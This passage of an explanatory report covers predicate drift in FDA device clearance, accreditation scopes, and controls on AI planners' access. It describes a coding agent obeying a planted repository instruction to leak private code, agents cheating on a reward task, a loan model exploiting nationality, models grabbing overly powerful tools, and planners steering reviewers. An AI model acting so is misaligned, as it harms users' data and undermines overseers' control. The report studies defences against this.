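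By 2010 the joint replacement registry for England and Wales had reported that about 13% of patients with the device needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year. *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012) reports that more than 500,000 Americans had received metal-on-metal hips of various kinds.

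Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem. This seems likely, because the difference was already clear in the Australian registry between nine months and a year after surgery, when the device's rate of repeat surgery was about 2.6 times that of other conventional total hip replacements.

Comparing the ASR XL with its oldest predecessors would not have been a good safeguard, since those hips had failed too. An old device may be a bad standard even though it is a fixed one. To limit drift, a fixed standard has to specify an acceptable result, such as a maximum rate of repeat surgery after five years.

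The ASR XL was also a high-risk device that should not have been on the 510(k) route for long. The 1976 law let some class III devices use this route only until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or required premarket approval. In December 2012, 19 device types were still using the exception.

### Mesh in a new part of the body

Surgeons have used Mersilene Mesh, a polyester net, to repair hernias since 1954. In 1996, the FDA cleared the ProteGen Sling, a mesh for the pelvic floor, by comparing it with Mersilene. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* points out that nobody had tested Mersilene in that part of the body. In its 1999 guidance, the FDA asked mesh manufacturers how much force would tear or burst the material, but not how it held up under repeated strain.

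Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues (2017), in *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, found 61 mesh devices whose clearance ultimately relied on two older products, Mersilene and ProteGen. Surgeons place the mesh through the vagina to support organs that have slipped out of position. None of the 61 submissions contained clinical trial evidence. For meshes that researchers later tested in randomized trials, the first results appeared a median of five years after clearance, and in one case 14 years after.

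A review of the trials concluded that permanent mesh may make prolapse less likely to return, but that patients had more repeat operations and more bladder damage. When surgeons started using mesh, they had no way to weigh these effects from the chain of comparisons used to approve it.

In 2012 the FDA ordered manufacturers to study the safety of mesh already on sale. Heneghan and colleagues checked 119 of these orders in March 2017. In 79 cases the manufacturer had stopped selling the device, and in 26 it had dropped the use in question. Eleven orders had led to seven studies, none of which had results yet. Withdrawing a product protects future patients, but people who already have the implant still don't know how risky it is. A laboratory would have the same problem if it removed a doubtful protocol from its catalog without finding out how the protocol had affected shared equipment.

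In January 2016 the FDA moved transvaginal mesh for prolapse to class III, so manufacturers had to show that it was safe and effective in its own right. In 2019 the agency ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling it because they had not shown this.

### When a predicate turns out to be faulty

*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) examined 77 meshes of all kinds that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. Most cited a single predicate, the earlier device used for comparison, which had typically entered the market only about four and a half years before. But that predicate had predicates of its own, and tracing them back gave a median of 33 ancestors over an average of seven generations. Recalling a device doesn't automatically affect the devices descended from it.

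Manufacturers recalled three meshes in this network for serious flaws in design or material after three to five years on the market. By then other manufacturers had used them as predicates. Of the 74 recent meshes with a known ancestry, 12 (16%) descended from at least one of the three. Some of the 12 may not share the flaw, because a device can copy one feature of its predicate and change another. But submissions list only the immediate predicates, so a reviewer could easily miss a recalled device three generations back.

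A manufacturer may cite a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate, even if it knows about the recall. The exceptions are devices that the FDA formally removed from the market or that a court found adulterated or misbranded.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined the most serious recalls, those for devices with a high probability of causing harm or death. Among 127 devices that had such a recall between 2017 and 2021 and whose predicates were identified, 56 (44.1%) had a predicate with the same kind of recall. Devices descended from recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely as devices in a matched group to have a serious recall of their own (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

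The 44.1% covers only devices that had already gone wrong, so it is much higher than the share among devices in general. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023), by Everhart and colleagues, covers 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018, and only 6.1% of them cited a predicate with an ongoing recall. The study counted moderately serious recalls as well as the most serious ones.

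Inherited flaws are one explanation for the higher risk. Another is that a device and its predicate often come from the same company, so they may share a factory or supplier. The matching may not have removed this effect. Under either explanation, a reviewer has reason to look harder at a request whose ancestor was faulty.

Everhart and colleagues also found that devices citing more predicates had more recalls. The chance of a recall averaged 11.4%, and it was 1.25 percentage points higher with each increase of one standard deviation in the number of predicates. This is consistent with the hip case, but the effect is small. Devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls, perhaps because problems with an older product have had more time to appear.

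### The case for comparison

The Institute of Medicine found that 510(k), which reviews new devices by comparison with older ones, is generally faster, cheaper and less burdensome than premarket approval for both manufacturers and the FDA. Karaca-Mandic, one of the researchers on the Everhart study, still defended the route, saying in Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) that it "energizes innovation and competition". But the Institute of Medicine's committee concluded that nobody had the information to tell whether 510(k) helps or hinders innovation.

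Most of the devices also seem to be fine. Nearly 89% of the devices in the Everhart study had no recall of the kinds it counted. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found recalls for 6.2% of 3,194 cleared devices in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, and only 0.3% had one of the most serious kind. But a recall happens only after somebody notices a problem, and the committee judged the data on devices in use too poor to show how safe they were.

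The evidence is less clear on whether the stricter route, premarket approval, does better. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of 510(k) devices over time. High-risk devices are the ones that need premarket approval, so this doesn't show that clinical trials are useless. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* reports the opposite pattern for 20 large companies, whose recalls equaled 17.8% of their 510(k) devices and 1.6% of those with premarket approval. The answer depends heavily on how researchers count devices and which ones they compare.

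Small changes also matter on the stricter route, premarket approval, where a manufacturer files a supplement to modify an approved device. In *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, one additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. Some of those supplements may have been attempts to fix a device that already had problems. Even so, devices still need monitoring after a demanding first review.

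The committee did not think unsafe devices had caused a public health crisis, and it regarded the long use of older devices as some evidence in their favor. But it objected to the 510(k) standard, concluding that it could not become a real test of safety and effectiveness as long as a device only had to match any previously cleared one. It recommended that Congress replace 510(k) once the FDA had gathered enough information to design something better.

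Congress has not replaced 510(k), which is still the main route to the American market. The changes since then have been narrower. A 2012 law made it easier for the FDA to move the remaining high-risk devices off the route. In 2019 the agency introduced an option for some well-understood products, such as bone screws and certain catheters. Their manufacturers can show that a device meets FDA performance criteria instead of testing it against a predicate. In February 2026 the FDA brought an international standard, ISO 13485, into its rules on how manufacturers control quality.

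The 2019 option is the closest of these to a remedy for drift. It also shows why regulators don't use fixed criteria for everything, since someone has to know what good performance is before writing the criteria. People know this for a bone screw, but they may not know it for a new kind of implant or a protocol that nobody has run before.

On this evidence, comparison works reasonably well when the new device is nearly a copy of one with a good record. It worked badly for the hip and the mesh because they involved a new combination or a new use, and because nobody had properly tested the earlier devices they were based on.

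### Approving changes before anyone makes them

A reviewer can also approve a range of future changes at once, and the FDA has developed a system for doing this with devices that contain AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. This approach suits a metal hip implant better than software that developers want to retrain on new data.

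The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out the alternative. A manufacturer submits a plan along with the device, and if the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The plan has three parts:

- **A description of the modifications.** MedTech Dive reports that each must be specific enough for the manufacturer to test. The manufacturer also has to state whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether every hospital will get the same one.
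- **A modification protocol.** This covers how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, including the results that a change must achieve.
- **An impact assessment.** This weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan doesn't give blanket permission for software that keeps learning by itself, for a new intended use, or for replacing the device's model with any other.

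Fibresolve, an AI program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has already been updated under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to reach the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without the disease it correctly rules out). The developers also had to check that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

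The fixed targets prevent drift here. Suppose a program starts with a sensitivity of 90%, and each update may be up to two points worse than the last version. Five updates could bring it down to 80%. If every update must also reach 85%, a third two-point drop would be rejected because it would bring sensitivity to 84%. Comparison with the previous version can still catch a decline in one group of patients that doesn't show in the overall figure.

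Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that most manufacturers of AI devices don't use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which the researchers consider a missed opportunity. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a European proposal to adopt such plans, notes that they cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and that developers of innovative AI often can't foresee them. This may be one reason so few manufacturers use the plans. With so few in use, there is little basis for judging whether they make devices safer.

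A laboratory using an AI planner would face the same difficulty. It could approve other temperatures or sugars for a protocol in advance, but it could not usefully pre-approve a method it does not yet know it will need. Requests for such methods take the most judgment.

### Laboratories that add their own methods

Testing laboratories have used a looser arrangement for much longer. A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water may be accredited, meaning that an independent body has checked its competence. The scope of the accreditation is the testing it covers. A laboratory with a fixed scope needs the accreditation body's agreement before it adds a method. A flexible scope describes a kind of testing, and the laboratory can add methods of that kind by itself.

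The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), an association of accreditation bodies, covers both types in G18, its *Guideline for the Formulation of Scopes of Accreditation for Laboratories* (2010, revised 2024). According to ANSI's *Flexible Scope of Accreditation for Laboratories*, a laboratory may be able to claim accreditation for a changed method before anyone assesses the change. The accreditation body approves the laboratory's ability to choose and test methods, and later checks how well the laboratory did so.

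*Policy and Guidance on Flexible Scopes*, from the British accreditation body UKAS, allows a laboratory's accreditation scope to be partly fixed and partly flexible. An AI planner's laboratory could likewise let its staff add new sugars to a protocol without a full review but require one for every new enzyme.

The hard part is describing the "kind" of method. Luxembourg's rules, published by Portail Qualité, distinguish the measurement principle (the physical, chemical or biological phenomenon behind a test) from the method (the general sequence of operations). If its scope were flexible about methods but not principles, a laboratory that identifies metals by the light they absorb could add a metal, or test wine as well as water, but would have to apply before identifying them by the mass of their atoms instead.

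Some accreditation bodies allow flexible scopes only in certain fields, and ILAC has acknowledged that laboratories and their customers can find the idea hard to understand. It is hard to find published studies on whether laboratories with flexible scopes make more mistakes than others. Flexible scopes have been used for a long time, which suggests that they are workable, but this is weak evidence about how many bad methods get approved.

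Accreditation, like Ginkgo's certification of its protocols, covers whether a method works but not whether it has side effects. It also relies on staff who will still be there when the assessors return. If an AI planner decided whether a new method fell within an approved kind, it would be reviewing its own request.

### What a range leaves to decide

Approving a range spares the reviewer many small decisions, but whoever sets the range has to anticipate everything it includes. Suppose a laboratory approves "any standard buffer between pH 6 and 7", thinking of the mild salt solutions biologists use every day. That approval also covers cacodylate, a standard buffer in electron microscopy that works in this range and contains arsenic. If cacodylate had been requested separately, a reviewer would probably have questioned it on seeing the name.

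Approving a range for each setting can also allow combinations that no one has tested. If a protocol has ten adjustable settings, the laboratory can test each one at its minimum and maximum, with the others at their usual values, in 20 runs. Those runs include none of the 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>) combinations in which every setting is at its minimum or maximum. A planner looking for the cheapest recipe may well choose one of these combinations, since the best value of a setting is often the most extreme one allowed.

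The FDA's guidance has a section on modifying a plan that the agency has already authorized, and a laboratory would sometimes need to widen an approved range too. If the laboratory compares each new range only with the last one, the ranges can drift just as single devices did. It can avoid this by judging every proposed range against the same limit on harm, such as the amount of arsenic or corrosion it will accept, provided that somebody can measure the harm before approving the range.

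## What rules let a catalog grow without the requester choosing its shape?

A fixed limit on harm keeps an approved range from drifting, but it doesn't settle who proposes additions, when a reviewer considers them or how long they last. The main proposals for controlling growth address different problems and have different costs:

| Rule | What it should prevent | What the laboratory gives up |
|---|---|---|
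| No additions during a project | Influence by the planner while it works | Results that need a new method |
| Revision on fixed dates by outsiders | Pressure from the experiment at hand | Speed and some expertise |
| Expiry | A build-up of entries that nobody removes | Staff time for renewals |
| Cumulative review | Harm from combinations and small steps | More staff time as the catalog grows |
| Leases, a budget and a ceiling | Bursts of requests and forbidden combinations | Some legitimate combinations |
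| A stake on each request | Weak requests that might slip through | Some good requests |
| Training on approval of each step | A learned habit of steering reviewers | Good strategies that people can't foresee |

### Never adding during a project

The strictest rule is to fix the catalog when a project starts and refuse every expansion request until the project ends. The planner then can't wear a reviewer down or benefit from an approval during the project. The reviewer makes every decision before the project starts, when no experiment is waiting on the answer.

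Farquhar and colleagues consider a similar restriction for AI agents in general. They think limiting an agent to safe actions is sensible when people know which actions are risky, as in managing a data center's workload. They doubt that this will be enough for general-purpose agents, because there are usually many ways to do something and the boundary around the safe ones is hard to draw. A laboratory with one measurement method, like the one in Toronto, could draw that boundary fairly easily, but a laboratory that takes on any question in biology could not.

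The obvious drawback of strictness is lost results. In *AgentBetta*, Babu (2026) tested a system that starts a software agent with few tools and low limits, then adds what seems to be missing when the agent fails. On 58 simulated tasks, an agent that had to keep the lean setup completed 6.9%, while AgentBetta completed 91.4%. This gap exaggerates the loss from strictness, because Babu designed only 15 of the benchmark's 245 tasks to be possible with what the agent already had. The protein experiment at Ginkgo doesn't establish the size of the loss either, because nobody tested the best recipes without the added reagents.

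Strict rules also encourage workarounds. Ullrich's team kept growing its insulin clones after learning that NIH had not certified the plasmid, and staff who can't add a protocol can still run the experiment by hand. AI models can react to obstacles similarly. Some of the models that Parkinson and colleagues tested switched to needlessly powerful tools after ordinary ones failed. People who know they can't add anything later also have a reason to ask for a very broad catalog at the start.

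For a project of a few weeks with familiar methods, these drawbacks are small and the strict rule seems right. They grow when the project is longer or when people know less about it beforehand.

### Revising on fixed dates

A laboratory could instead collect requests and decide on them together a few times a year. No single experiment would then dominate the decision, and the reviewer could compare the candidates. In the earlier example of six candidates, the reviewer would see that D was better than C, if somebody had proposed D.

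If requests arrive evenly and the laboratory revises its catalog every three months, the average wait is about six and a half weeks. That would be a long wait for a one-day experiment, but it might have made little difference to GPT-5's six-month campaign at Ginkgo, where the team added the requested reagents only twice.

The people who decide should have no stake in the project, because a scientist who needs the result will find it hard to refuse a request. But outsiders know less about the experiment, and in a new field few of them may understand it at all, as NIH found with recombinant DNA. The project's staff could answer their questions without voting. The outsiders should also look for candidate protocols themselves, since a batch containing only protocols the planner selected would still let it determine their choices.

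Studies that compare fixed review dates with review on request are hard to find, so the case for fixed dates rests mostly on reasoning. Fixed dates deal well with urgency and let reviewers compare requests, but they don't stop a patient planner from preparing its requests for the next date.

### Entries that expire

An entry with an expiry date leaves the catalog on that date unless somebody renews it. Phones automatically revoke permissions only from unused apps, whereas expiry also forces a decision about entries in regular use.

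Suppose a laboratory adds ten entries a year, and each lasts two years before it needs renewal. If reviewers renew half of the entries that come due, the catalog settles at about 40 entries. If they renew 90%, it settles at about 200. Expiry therefore does little to limit the catalog's size if reviewers renew entries out of habit. It also adds work, since even the catalog of 40 needs about 20 renewal decisions a year, twice the number of additions.

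Reviewers would make better decisions about a catalog entry if they knew what happens without it. After AgentBetta completed a task, it reduced one part of its setup at a time and ran the task again. Babu reports that 56.4% of 2,393 such trials still succeeded, including half of the 156 that removed a tool. All 314 trials that reduced memory, resource budgets or limits on time and interaction failed, so whatever the tasks didn't need was concentrated in a few other parts of the setup.

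Repeating a simulated task uses almost no resources, but repeating a laboratory experiment uses up materials. A laboratory could save some materials by leaving the entry out of an experiment it already planned to run. Testing one removal at a time can also mislead. If two solvents can replace each other, the work will succeed when either one is removed but may fail when both are.

AgentBetta also saved its successful setups and reused them for similar tasks. It needed fewer attempts as a result, but it didn't start with a smaller setup. Babu explains that a success proves a setup was sufficient but doesn't prove that every part of it was necessary. Likewise, a project can succeed without needing everything in its catalog, so a renewal form should include a question about what the entry made possible.

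### Judging the whole catalog

Expiry limits how long a mistake lasts, but a catalog can become harmful even if every entry is recent and useful. Chu calls it capability creep when an agent gathers more access over a series of authorized steps than any one task requires.

Cumulative review deals with this by judging the catalog as it would stand after each addition. Suppose each new solvent shortens the life of a shared seal by 1%, and the laboratory refuses any solvent that shortens it by more than 2%. Twelve solvents could each pass and together shorten the seal's life by about 11%. If the laboratory instead limits the total loss to 5%, it will refuse the sixth solvent.

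This guards against selection as well as small steps, because it doesn't depend on why the planner asked. But somebody has to measure the harms and total them, and some harms can't simply be summed. A reviewer also can't read every combination in a growing catalog, so the review needs rules that software can check, such as a list of properties that the planner must never have together.

### Elastic least privilege

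Parkinson and colleagues built such a check into elastic least privilege, their October 2026 proposal for AI agents that use software tools. An agent normally has few permissions. It can get more for a short time, but doing so uses up part of a budget.

The permissions an agent always holds are its *baseline*, and they don't use up its budget. The *envelope* is the larger set it can borrow from, which only the agent's owner can widen. The *ceiling* is a list of combinations that the agent may never have, however much budget it has left. In the paper's example, an agent may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send things outside, the three things that made the GitHub attack possible.

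The software tracks these properties for a whole session, including those of permissions the agent has already given back, because an agent that has read a private file may still have its contents in memory after losing access to the file.

Each loan, called a *lease*, has a time limit. In the example, the agent can borrow read permission for up to 60 minutes and write permission for up to 20. It can return a permission early to save budget. If the budget runs out, the software withdraws everything the agent has borrowed.

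The cost per minute is

*s* × (*h*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> + ...),

with one *hw* term for each borrowed permission.

- *w* is the power of the permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering.
- *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. It equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of that combination's properties that the session already has. With one of the three properties *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The software refuses the third.
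- *h* is a surcharge for repeated requests. It starts at 1, and each earlier request adds up to 0.25, an amount that halves every 30 minutes. Refused requests count too.

Splitting a large request into small ones doesn't reduce the charge, because the charge depends on what access the agent holds, not on how it got that access. Suppose an agent has read untrusted input and borrows read access to eight private repositories. Before the surcharge, its charge is 3 × 8 = 24 units a minute, whether it asked once or eight times. The surcharge makes the total higher for eight separate requests than for one. An agent would do better to ask for everything at once, which also lets a person judge the whole request.

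Permissions can use more units together than separately. In another of the paper's examples, an agent has to repair a program in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Writing alone would use 9, because the ability to change a public repository brings the session closer to the forbidden combination. Together they use 12, more than the sum of 10.5, because the higher multiplier applies to reading as well.

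### The hijacked coding agent

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the rules with a coding agent whose budget holds 600 units and refills at five units a minute. Its user asks it to summarize the discussions in a public repository. One discussion contains a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it, and the agent obeys.

| Minute | What the agent does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
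| 92 to 99 | Requests read access to one private repository a minute | The software grants all eight, and the cost climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute |
| 96 | Requests permission to propose a change to the public repository, which would let it publish the code | The software refuses because of the ceiling |
| 100 | Requests a ninth private repository | The budget can't cover it, so the request goes to the owner |
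| Just after 110 | Still holds eight repositories | The budget runs out and the agent loses all eight |
| 125 | Again requests permission to propose a public change | The software refuses, because the session has included private data |

A loan requires enough budget for ten minutes at the new rate. By minute 100 the agent has about 450 units left, but nine repositories would require about 590. With the same settings but no surcharge, it could have borrowed 13.

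The budget's ceiling prevents the leak by limiting the agent to reading eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each. It also makes the owner's decision easier. The software adds the agent's later requests to the pending one, so the owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories during a job that needs none of them.

Parkinson and colleagues produced the example with a short simulation, using settings chosen for illustration, and state that it is not an empirical result. More generally, they can guarantee that over any period, the power an agent borrows, multiplied by how long it holds that power, can't exceed the starting budget plus the refill and any extra the owner approves. With these settings, the limit for an hour would be 900 units. The guarantee holds however the agent behaves, but only if the agent has no way to act except through the software. It also limits exposure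 rather than harm, since an agent can leak a file in seconds.

A laboratory could apply the same idea to physical properties. Its ceiling might forbid a planner from combining a sealed vessel with heat, and the record that a vessel is sealed would have to last until somebody opened or removed it. Like the permission records, this would sometimes block safe work, such as heating an open vessel while a sealed one sits on another bench.

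The scheme doesn't settle how the catalog should grow. Regular use of a permission prompts a review, which can add the permission to the baseline. Parkinson and colleagues warn that individually reasonable additions can still add up to too much access. A planner that favors one protocol would borrow it often, and so keep putting it forward for review. The formula also places no limit on how far the owner can widen the envelope.

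The surcharge and the multiplier also can't influence a planner that ignores prices. Earlier schemes of this kind charged human employees, who had a reason to save their budget because running out could bring an audit, but an AI agent doesn't fear an audit. Still, Parkinson and colleagues made models slower to choose powerful tools by adding labels that included a cost. In a test of two small models on 100 tasks, most of the labels' effect remained when 30% of the costs were random. None of these models had a budget that could run out, so the experiment doesn't show how a planner would behave under the full scheme.

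### AgentBetta's fixed boundary

AgentBetta also keeps expansion inside a boundary that people set in advance. When the agent fails, the software looks for the cause in eight parts of the agent's setup, including its tools, permissions and time limits. It then expands only the parts that seem to be at fault. If the cause is a missing permission, AgentBetta can write a narrow request for it, but a separate system has to grant it. Some operations stay forbidden whatever the agent requests.

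In Babu's simulation, this narrow approach recovered from almost as many failures as expanding everything at once. AgentBetta recovered from 89.0% of initial failures, typically by changing one part. The system that expanded everything recovered from 91.7%, but it changed all eight parts and gave the agent five more tools. AgentBetta never diagnosed a shortage that didn't exist, though it missed about 65% of the cases in which the agent lacked a tool. A reviewer could similarly ask which failure shows that a protocol is missing and why the existing ones can't fix it.

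Results on real tasks were mixed. AgentBetta did slightly better than a simpler agent on 191 tasks that involved choosing software functions, but it cost more. On eight programming problems, it succeeded in 6% of runs, compared with 75% for a specialized agent.

AgentBetta activated no unauthorized permissions in the controlled tests. In the comparisons with other agents, no agent carried out a forbidden operation, but all of them used the same enforcement software, so Babu credits that software for the result. In both AgentBetta and elastic least privilege, people set the outer boundary, but neither design includes a way for them to judge which requests to believe. The planner can influence the boundary only through what it asks for or uses.

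### Making weak requests costly

Another approach is to make requesters lose something when their requests turn out to be weak. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) study this in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* using the example of drug companies, which know more about their products than the regulator does. A company pays $10 million for a clinical trial, and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing by luck.

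If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to earn 5% of that, or $5 million. After costs, it loses $5 million on average, so it has no reason to apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects a profit of $40 million. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and an 80% chance that an effective drug passes, about 56% of the approved drugs would be useless.

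To make bluffing unprofitable, the regulator has to keep the chance of a false approval at or below the cost of applying divided by the value of approval. For the $1 billion drug, that limit is 1%. Bates and colleagues show that rules that meet this limit give the best worst-case protection to a regulator who doesn't know how many applicants are bluffing.

They also applied the idea to simplified versions of the FDA's procedures, with trials that cost $50 million in total. A placebo that would be worth $10 billion if approved loses an average of $44 million when the procedure requires two successful trials. Under the loosest procedure, which accepts one success out of two, the same placebo has an expected profit of $444 million.

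Requesters can improve their chances of approval by collecting data until the results look good. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) address this by scoring the evidence. The score starts at 1, and for a useless product the chance that it ever reaches a level *a* is at most 1/*a*. A reward *r* at that level therefore pays a useless product at most *r*/*a* on average. The regulator can offer several rewards, as long as these limits add up to no more than the cost of entry. If entry costs 10, it can offer 20 at a score of 4 and another 100 at a score of 20, since 20/4 + 100/20 = 10. A laboratory could similarly allow a new protocol on a small scale first and extend its use as the evidence grows.

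High stakes can also deter good requests, especially from people who dislike risk. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, look for an approval threshold that balances wrong approvals against wrong refusals when applicants adjust to it, and check their model against public data on drug approvals. In *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026), the regulator pays part of the testing cost. This should attract more good applicants, but it also makes bluffing cheaper. If the regulator paid half of the $10 million, the company would risk only $5 million, and the false approval rate for the $1 billion drug would have to fall from 1% to 0.5%.

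An AI planner has no money to stake on a request, but it may have a fixed number of experiments. Suppose each request uses up ten of its plates for testing, and an approved protocol would save it 100 plates later. If the tests wrongly pass an unwanted protocol 5% of the time, the planner loses five plates on average by requesting one. If the protocol would save 1,000 plates, the planner gains 40 on average. These are the drug company's numbers, with plates in place of millions of dollars. The prospect of losing plates deters the planner only if its training or instructions make it value them.

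Future access is another possible stake. Chugg and colleagues mention work by Nguyen and others in which the regulator uses future access to testing to influence what a requester submits. Similarly, a laboratory could reduce a planner's quota of requests after a bad one. This would not deter a planner that considers only today's experiment. To be deterred, a planner must value what future requests would bring, which also gives it a reason to influence its reviewers. It may be safer to place the stake on the team that forwards the request, since its members already care about next year's budget.

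A stake also deters only the faults that the test can detect. In the example of six candidates, the planner's claim that C helps with the experiment is true. If the laboratory tests only for usefulness, C passes and the planner keeps its stake. The test would have to measure side effects, and the laboratory might have to hold the stake for a year or more until they appeared.

### Training on approval instead of outcomes

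A developer can instead train the planner not to optimize for later requests. Farquhar and colleagues designed a method for this called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval).

Where ordinary reinforcement learning counts later rewards toward an action, MONA uses an overseer's approval:

- Ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval now

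The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, and it must not depend on what happens afterward. A planner trained this way can still request a protocol for an experiment next month if the overseer sees why that makes sense. But if the experiment succeeds, its success doesn't reinforce whatever persuaded the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on the programming, loan and camera tasks, in which an early action can prepare a later reward. On the programming task, the MONA model's code scored lower on the tests the model had written for itself but higher on separate, more thorough tests. In the loan data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality.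 The MONA model scored about as well as possible without it, and its decisions didn't get worse when the researchers changed the nationality on the applications.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for the camera task from the original experiment's published data. The agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The agent trained with MONA never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of runs.

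That approval came from a perfect overseer, which no laboratory has. Heath also tried overseers that had learned from examples. The best run again had no cheating, but only 11.9% of the behavior was as intended. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so they may not have had time to learn the task. This makes the lack of cheating weak evidence, since an agent that rarely completes a simple task is unlikely to manage a more complicated cheat.

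Under MONA, the planner learns only strategies that the overseer can recognize as good, so it can miss better ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have found it. The laboratory equivalent would be an odd reagent that works when nobody expects it to. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the systems of the time were too weak to justify this loss, so they advised against using MONA on them and proposed it for much more capable ones.

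MONA also doesn't prevent misbehavior within a single step. A planner can still learn to write a misleading request if the overseer approves of it. And if the overseer scores a request after seeing the experiment's result, the original incentive returns.

For a catalog, MONA mainly addresses the learned incentive to win approvals for the sake of later rewards. It does little about selection, which doesn't depend on later rewards. An overseer who knew the six candidates' side effects could score C below D, but a reviewer could do the same without MONA.
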